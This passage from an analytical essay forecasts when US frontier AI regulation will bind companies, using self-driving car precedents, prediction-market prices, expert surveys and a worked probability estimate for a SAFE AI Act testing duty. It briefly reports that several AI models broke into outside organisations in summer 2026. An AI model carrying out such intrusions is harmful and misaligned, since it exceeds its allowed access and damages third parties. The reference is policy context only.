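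A forecaster who asked when Congress would require approval for AI models would still have no answer, but one who asked when the government would first block a public model would have one. Like NHTSA's 2021 order requiring companies to report self-driving crashes, the June order needed no new statute. But it went much further, and companies had no application date to prepare for.

### What followed the accidents

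Many people expect an accident to break the deadlock over AI law. They argue that a visible harm makes the danger concrete, gives supporters a deadline and makes it embarrassing to block a bill. Several AI models broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, which tested this theory. The table compares the response with what followed three self-driving crashes. It also includes Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a demonstration of hacking ability rather than an accident.

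| Event | What governments did next | Federal statute by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, 2016 | No binding federal rule | None |
| Uber crash in Tempe, March 2018 | Arizona barred Uber from testing | None; AV START died that December |
| Cruise crash in San Francisco, October 2023 | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | None |
| Mythos announcement, April 2026 | Executive order on voluntary testing; order against Fable 5 | None |
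| AI break-ins, summer 2026 | White House accord with the companies; a federal task force; formal EU requests for information; new bills | None |

The 2016 crash killed Joshua Brown a few weeks after Missy Cummings urged a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles. She writes in IEEE Spectrum that neither her appeal nor his death prompted the government to act. Foxx issued his voluntary guidance that September, but he had promised it before the crash. By 2023, Cummings had counted at least 25 confirmed deaths linked to automated driving in the United States, and Congress had still not passed a law.

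Accidents did prompt quick action from officials who already had the power to act. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. After the AI break-ins, the White House got the leading laboratories to sign a voluntary accord on 29 September and set up its Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, by early October. The force later set the December deadline for hiring auditors.

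An accident also affects permissive and restrictive bills differently. The Tempe crash gave opponents of AV START an argument against putting more self-driving cars on the road, whereas an AI incident gives supporters of a restrictive bill a reason to pass it. On 16 September 2026, more than a dozen groups cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts in a letter to the Senate, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. Within three months, the SAFE AI Act contained government-set standards, and all three main proposals left stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues say that vague statements from politicians had turned into concrete text.

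The incidents don't fully explain this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act came out in June, before most of them, and Mythos had already persuaded Trahan. The November elections also strengthened the Democrats, who wanted to keep state laws. A successful demonstration of self-driving encouraged people to expect the product too soon, while a successful demonstration of AI seems to have moved legislators faster than the early warnings did.

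More bills are also weak evidence that one will pass. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacked as comprehensive government control of AI. That same month the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the companies were responsible for making their models safe. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, the AI measure heading for a House vote that week concerned who would pay for data centres' power connections. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the industry's warnings met political resistance in Washington. At hearings in early December, members of both parties attacked a technology executive over Nvidia's chips reaching China.

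Accidents have so far sped up the early stages of AI law, where a politician can act alone or publish a text, but there is no evidence yet that they speed up enactment. In the closest comparison, self-driving cars, three well-known crashes over seven years led to no federal statute.

The companies' pauses have had a mixed effect. A pause can suggest that the danger is real, but opponents of regulation can also cite it as proof that companies can slow down on their own. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, responded to Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, by telling the companies to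 go ahead and stop pretending they needed permission.

### Companies that ask for rules

Carmakers mostly asked for permission to deploy self-driving cars, whereas the leading AI companies have moved in about a year from supporting transparency to asking Congress to restrain them. Anthropic has moved furthest in public. In 2025 it backed transparency laws, and Amodei says it helped pass them in California, New York and, in early 2026, Illinois. In June 2026 he argued that transparency was no longer enough and that regulators should require technical testing of frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added that a federal law should override state laws only in the narrow area it covers.

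In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow the growth of capabilities because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction of the proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, but he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

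*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for limits or regulation at about the same time. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". These accounts can both be true, since company leaders welcomed the general idea but the lawmakers who would have to vote for it were less keen.

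Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. He argued that mandatory assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb but a firm that builds many small custom models cannot. Whether this objection holds depends on whom the law covers. The FRONTIER Act sets duties by the size of the developer, and California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so neither would put those costs on a start-up. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Extending the law to these models would address that concern but strengthen Sacks's argument.

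Anthropic's conduct fits both views of its motives. It moved more than 100 staff towards safety work and accepted a delay that Amodei called very substantial given how close the race is. But he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. That could mean it would lose too much by slowing down alone, which is the usual argument for a law, or that it wants rules mainly for its competitors. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. The November outline sounds stronger, but it is a list of principles, and draft legal text is better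 evidence of what a company will accept.

Industry support has been a poor predictor of federal law. Driverless-car companies wanted AV START, but Congress never passed it. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, and those talks have not produced a law either. By late November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had enacted none of what he asked for. Support from AI companies may even put off some legislators. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers and White House officials describe the industry's leaders as a growing political liability.

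Anthropic says it helped to pass three state laws on frontier AI. These laws asked companies to publish safety frameworks that the largest developers already had, so supporting them required little change, and Anthropic may have chosen bills that were likely to succeed. In Europe, the chief executives' opposition did not stop the duties on general-purpose models. These cases suggest that industry support removes one group of opponents but leaves the others in place. A forecaster should also ask whether a company supports a named bill in its current wording, since the trial lawyers came out against AV START after reading the whole draft.

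### Which errors carry over

The errors about legal procedure carry over almost unchanged to forecasts of AI regulation. Forecasters will still assume that a law applies as soon as it is enacted, overlook the rules that agencies have to write, and count a bill's supporters instead of the people who can stop it. Vague terms also remain a problem, since politicians use "AI regulation" to mean anything from a published safety plan to a licence.

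Self-driving cars took longer to arrive than forecasters expected, but someone who responded by adding several years to every claim about AI capability would have underestimated both AI's progress since 2022 and the urgency of new rules. Many people also believed that the law was holding back self-driving cars, whereas AI models reached users before there were rules for them. Accidents made the pending federal bill on self-driving cars harder to pass, but an AI accident gives supporters of a bill an argument for it.

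Nobody knows yet whether rapid AI progress will push Congress to act sooner or keep changing what a law would need to cover before members can agree on a text. The effects of the government's new practice of blocking models without a statute are also unclear. Bullock hopes the improvised order against Fable 5 will persuade Congress to write a proper framework, but NHTSA's use of old laws to regulate driverless cars has not persuaded Congress to write one for them.

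## Estimating when a frontier AI rule will take effect

Forecasters have put probabilities on some AI laws, but their track record is short, and most of the questions are about whether Congress will pass a bill rather than when anyone will have to comply with it. The probabilities are still useful for checking an estimate that also covers the stages after passage.

### What the markets priced

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 27 cents implies a chance of about 27%. Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, asked whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill in 2025. To qualify, a bill had to include at least one listed provision, such as a ban on creating certain AI systems, a limit on how companies train them, or a ban on certain uses. Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025* records 499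 traders and about $110,000 of trading. No qualifying bill passed, and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* shows the closed market with Yes at 0%.

Congress did pass one AI-related law that year, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It made publishing intimate deepfakes a crime. The law did not count because it punishes the person who publishes the image and does not limit the AI system. A trader who had read only the market's title might reasonably have expected it to count.

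Polymarket then asked the same question with a deadline at the end of 2026. Kalshi, an American exchange, asked whether "AI regulation" would become law by 1 January 2027. The table gives three prices, from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, Orrery, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, with the Brier score each would receive.

| Market | Date of price | Chance of a law | Score if No | Score if Yes |
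|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | March 2026 | 32% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Polymarket | 25 April 2026 | 27% | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Kalshi | Early June 2026 | 17% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

With less than four weeks left and none of the main frontier bills enacted, both markets will probably resolve No. The scores would then look fairly good, but a forecast of 0% would have scored better.

Kalshi's price should have fallen between March and June even if nothing had happened in Congress, because less time remained. If a law was equally likely to pass in any month, a 32% chance with nine and a half months left would become 1 − 0.68^(7 ÷ 9.5), or about 25%, with seven months left. The price was 17%, so traders had also become more pessimistic. A forecaster who compares two prices for the same deadline should make this correction before attributing the change to news.

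Kalshi's rules don't closely match what most people would call AI safety regulation. A law that stopped Americans from using a foreign chatbot would count. A federal copy of California's SB 53 probably would not, because the list of restrictions doesn't include publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. The June 2026 order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 did not count because Kalshi requires a bill to become law, which it checks with the Library of Congress. The market also resolves when the bill becomes law, even if its requirements take effect years later.

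Few people trade these contracts. ClearMarket lists $31 of trading on Kalshi's market in one day and $7,100 since it opened. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that Polymarket's price fell seven points in 24 hours, to 23%, with $151.51 in trading volume. It suggests that traders "may be reading new information", but one person trading a small sum could have caused the fall.

Markets can also overstate the chance of unlikely events when the deadline is far away. A trader who is sure that no law will pass can buy a No contract at 95 cents and collect $1 a year later, a return of about 5%. A savings account might pay nearly as much without the risk, so the trader has little reason to push the market's estimate below 5%. Exchanges that pay interest on open positions reduce this effect.

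### What experts expected

In their European expert survey, Ojanen and colleagues also asked how likely certain policies were, on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely. Only 9% of respondents thought it likely, and none very likely, that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models "in the next few years". About 46% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, though 48% thought such restrictions would be desirable or very desirable.

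The gap was wider for international rules. While 86% wanted strong global AI governance by the end of the decade, only 28% thought it likely. Politicians who promised AI laws within months rarely separated what they wanted from what they expected. The panel's method helps correct this by treating the two separately.

The survey's answers are hard to score. People could argue at length about whether the June 2026 order, which blocked one company's model, was a "severe" restriction on the technology. The survey also collected no percentages, so its answers can't be given a Brier score. A conventional Delphi study shows participants the group's answers and lets them revise their own, but this one used its second round for new questions and admitted new experts, so it was not a group forecast in the usual sense.

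The annual State of AI report more boldly forecast that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Two months later, in December, Trump issued an order against state AI laws, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to carry it out. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* scores the forecast as partially resolved, which is slightly generous because the order did not ban state laws. The forecast would also have been better as two questions, since a president can issue an order quickly but the courts usually take years to rule on one.

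Sarma and colleagues found that too few forecasting questions about advanced AI have resolved to show which methods are well calibrated. A method is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Even fewer questions about AI law have resolved. The 2025 market resolved once, and the two markets for 2026 cover nearly the same event. A forecaster therefore has to base most of the estimate on comparable laws.

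### How to build an estimate

A forecast should start with one duty and the companies it binds, because two laws may use the same words for different companies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June 2026 federal draft applied only to "frontier developers" with more than $50 million in gross revenue, whereas California and New York use revenue only to define "large" ones. A small company that trained a very large model would have had duties in California but none under the draft. The date when "frontier AI regulation takes effect" could therefore differ for the same company, depending on which law is used.

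A forecaster can split the path into enactment, secondary rules, application and enforcement. Subtracting any waiting period in the bill from the deadline gives the last day on which Congress could pass it. The forecaster can then estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities.

Each step takes its starting figure from a reference class. The table uses cases from American and European law.

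| Step | Comparable cases | Record | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts a law | Driverless-car bills, five Congresses from 2017 | None enacted | 14% per Congress |
| Congress enacts a law | General AI bills, two Congresses from 2023 | None enacted | 25% per Congress |
| Agencies finish rules on time | Dodd-Frank deadlines that had passed by 2013 | About two-fifths met | 40% |
| Agencies finish rules on time | Environmental deadlines, 1985 study | About 14% fully met | 14% |
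| Start date holds after enactment | Dates in enacted AI laws | Six of 11 held | 55% |
| Regulator uses its powers | EU duties on general-purpose models | First formal requests a year after duties began | One case only |

The first two figures come from Laplace's rule, which gives AI bills the higher chance mainly because their record is shorter. The 25% is therefore not evidence that Congress finds it easier to pass AI bills than self-driving car bills. The samples also overlap, since the same Congresses failed to pass both kinds of bill.

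Multiplying the chance that rules are ready by the chance that the date holds can count the same problem twice. The EU postponed its high-risk duties largely because the standards were late, so the 55% chance that a date holds already includes delays of that kind. Estimating how often a date holds when the rules are ready avoids this. If agencies finish on time in 40% of cases and the date holds in 75% of those, both happen in 30% of cases. To match the overall 55%, dates would also have to hold in about 42% of the cases where agencies finish late. That is plausible, since the EU's duties on general-purpose models started on time although their code of practice was late.

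If legislators do postpone a date, past postponements suggest a delay of about ten months. The EU's three postponed dates moved by 4, 12 and 16 months, New York's by about nine, Colorado's by 11 and California's for SB 942 by seven. The median of these delays is a better guide than the slip rate of a law postponed only once, because it uses several laws and doesn't depend on when legislators announced the change.

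The last task is to decide in advance which events should change the estimate, and which step each one affects. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers tied to things people can observe. For a federal AI bill, the following seem most useful:

- a public commitment by the president to sign the text, or by the Senate's leaders to give it floor time, which raises the chance of enactment;
- acceptance of the final wording by groups that opposed an earlier version, which does the same;
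- money and staff for the agency, then a draft of its standards, which raise the chance that the rules are ready;
- a bill to move the start date, or a vehicle such as a spending bill that could carry one, which lowers the chance that the date holds.

Reports of momentum and sponsors from both parties are weak evidence that a rule will take effect soon. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two bills, one on AI scams and one on AI-generated content in officials' publications, that each had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. In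 February, neither had moved past introduction.

### The SAFE AI Act by the end of 2028

The draft SAFE AI Act shows how the steps combine. It would require frontier developers to let government evaluators test their models, and to meet government safety standards, before using or releasing them. The forecast is whether this duty will bind any company by 31 December 2028, under the SAFE AI Act or another federal statute. Because the draft's duty would take effect 18 months after enactment, Congress would have to enact it by the end of June 2027, less than six months after the new Congress first meets.

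| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts a binding frontier AI law in 2027–28 | 30% | Assumed, from starting figures of 14% and 25% |
| The law is enacted by the end of June 2027, if at all | 20% | Assumed; an even spread over two years gives 25% |
| The law requires government testing and standards | 50% | Assumed; one of the three main bills has both |
| The standards and evaluators are ready in 18 months | 40% | Dodd-Frank record |
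| The start date then holds | 75% | Assumed; 55% for all dates in enacted AI laws |

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.009, or about 0.9%

The 30% estimate is higher than both starting figures because Congress has three serious bills, leading companies are asking for rules, and politicians expect AI to matter in the 2028 election. Hashim and colleagues point to articles in which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, urges his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards, and Lori Trahan says Democrats can't wait until 2028. But a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and could face a veto, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

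The 20% reflects how much Congress would have to do by June. The FRONTIER Act went from draft to introduction in seven weeks, which the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any issue. At that speed, the SAFE AI Act would be introduced in the new Congress in late January, leaving five months for committees and votes in both chambers. The Take It Down Act took about four months from introduction to signature in 2025, but it was much narrower, almost nobody voted against it, and the Senate had already passed a version the year before.

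The content of the final law is also uncertain. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, and Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes". Independent organisations could provide that outside review, as they would under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, so a compromise could drop the government evaluators and keep Maloy's support.

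The readiness estimate depends on whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have the staff to test every major model before its release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, about a similar proposal, that such a requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". It also suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be quicker to set up than a new industry of private assessors. That is a reason for more optimism than the Dodd-Frank record, which covers hundreds of rules, would justify. Europe's standards were late, which is a reason for less optimism, so 40% seems a fair compromise for the readiness estimate.

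The draft's emergency power to halt a model is much more likely to be in force by the end of 2028, because it would start almost immediately and needs no standards. Congress would have nearly all of 2027 and 2028 to enact it, and the other two main bills contain a similar power. If 80% of the possible laws included such a power, the chance that it was in force by then would be 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. A forecaster who asked only whether "the SAFE AI Act will take effect by 2028" could therefore defend either 1% or 24%, depending on which provision they meant.

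### How the estimate changes

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the estimate for the testing duty, except the last, which changes two because a shorter wait also gives officials less time.

| Change | Chance that the duty binds by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Chance of a frontier AI law rises from 30% to 60% | 1.8% |
| Chance of enactment by June 2027 rises from 20% to 50% | 2.3% |
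| The law is certain to include government testing and standards | 1.8% |
| Chance that the standards are ready rises from 40% to 80% | 1.8% |
| The date is certain to hold once the standards are ready | 1.2% |
| The wait falls from 18 months to six, and readiness from 40% to 20% | 1.4% |

Becoming certain that one condition will be met can multiply the estimate by at most 1 divided by that condition's current probability. Learning that a bill will be enacted in time could multiply the estimate by five, while learning that the rule won't be postponed could raise it by only a third. In early 2027, a forecaster should therefore spend most effort on the congressional calendar and leave the details of implementation until a bill looks likely to pass.

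The last row assumes a 60% chance that Congress, if it acts at all, does so by June 2028. A six-month wait gives Congress an extra year to pass the bill, but the gain is small because officials have only a third of the time to write the standards. If officials were just as likely to be ready, the estimate would be 2.7%. The estimate for the original draft would also be 2.7% if the deadline moved to the end of 2029, because Congress would again have until June 2028.

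Simply multiplying the five inputs can give too low an estimate, because they tend to rise together. A serious AI disaster would make a law more likely, and probably also faster, stricter and better funded. Suppose such a disaster has a one-in-ten chance of happening early in 2027, and that the inputs would then be 80%, 50%, 80%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 14.4%. Weighting that by one-tenth and the original estimate by nine-tenths gives about 2.3%, more than double the original. The disaster figures are generous, since the self-driving crashes and the AI break-ins of 2026 produced no federal statute.

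Raising all five probabilities to more optimistic values (50%, 40%, 70%, 60% and 90%) gives a combined probability of about 8%. Each input is debatable, but only an unusual combination would make the testing duty likely by the end of 2028.

If the president signed the bill on 30 June 2027 with the testing duty intact, only readiness and the start date would remain uncertain, and the chance would rise to 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. The next useful sign would be draft standards. If turning the draft into final standards took ten months, as it did for Britain's permit rules, officials with an 18-month deadline would need to publish a draft by about the eighth month, February 2028.

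Suppose agencies that finish on time publish a draft by then in 80% of cases, and late agencies do so in 30%. These figures are assumptions, but Bayes' rule shows what to do with them:

chance of readiness if a draft appears = (0.40 × 0.80) ÷ (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30) = 64%

If no draft appears, the same calculation gives (0.40 × 0.20) ÷ (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.70), or 16%. Multiplying by the 75% chance that the date holds gives final estimates of 48% with a draft and 12% without one. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions partly because they help people make decisions. A company planning for 2028 could use the question "If the act passes by June 2027, will the standards be final by the end of 2028?" well before anyone knows whether the act will pass.

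### New York's law, four weeks before it starts

New York's RAISE Act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. In June 2025, after the legislature had passed it, a forecaster could have asked whether its main duties would bind developers by that date. Only one comparable bill, California's SB 1047, had reached a governor, and Newsom had vetoed it. Laplace's rule therefore gives a signature a probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. RAISE was narrower than SB 1047, so 50% would have been a reasonable guess.

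The legislature's text had a 90-day wait, so a signature at the end of 2025 would have left nine months to spare. A date ordinarily had a 55% chance of holding, but some postponed dates would also have fallen within those nine months, so the assumed chance rises to 75%. The estimate in June 2025 would have been 0.50 × 0.75, or about 38%.

As of December 2026, the law has been enacted and its duties begin in less than four weeks. New York's legislature returns on 6 January, after the duties begin, so it would need a special session to postpone them. A federal court could still suspend the law, and the Justice Department has a task force to bring such cases. Allowing 5% for these risks leaves a 95% chance that the duties start on time.

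Enforcement remains much less certain, since even a safety framework as thin as xAI's can comply. The chance of a first penalty under the New York law by the end of 2027 might be 10% to 20%. No state frontier law is two years old yet, so there is little enforcement record to narrow that range.
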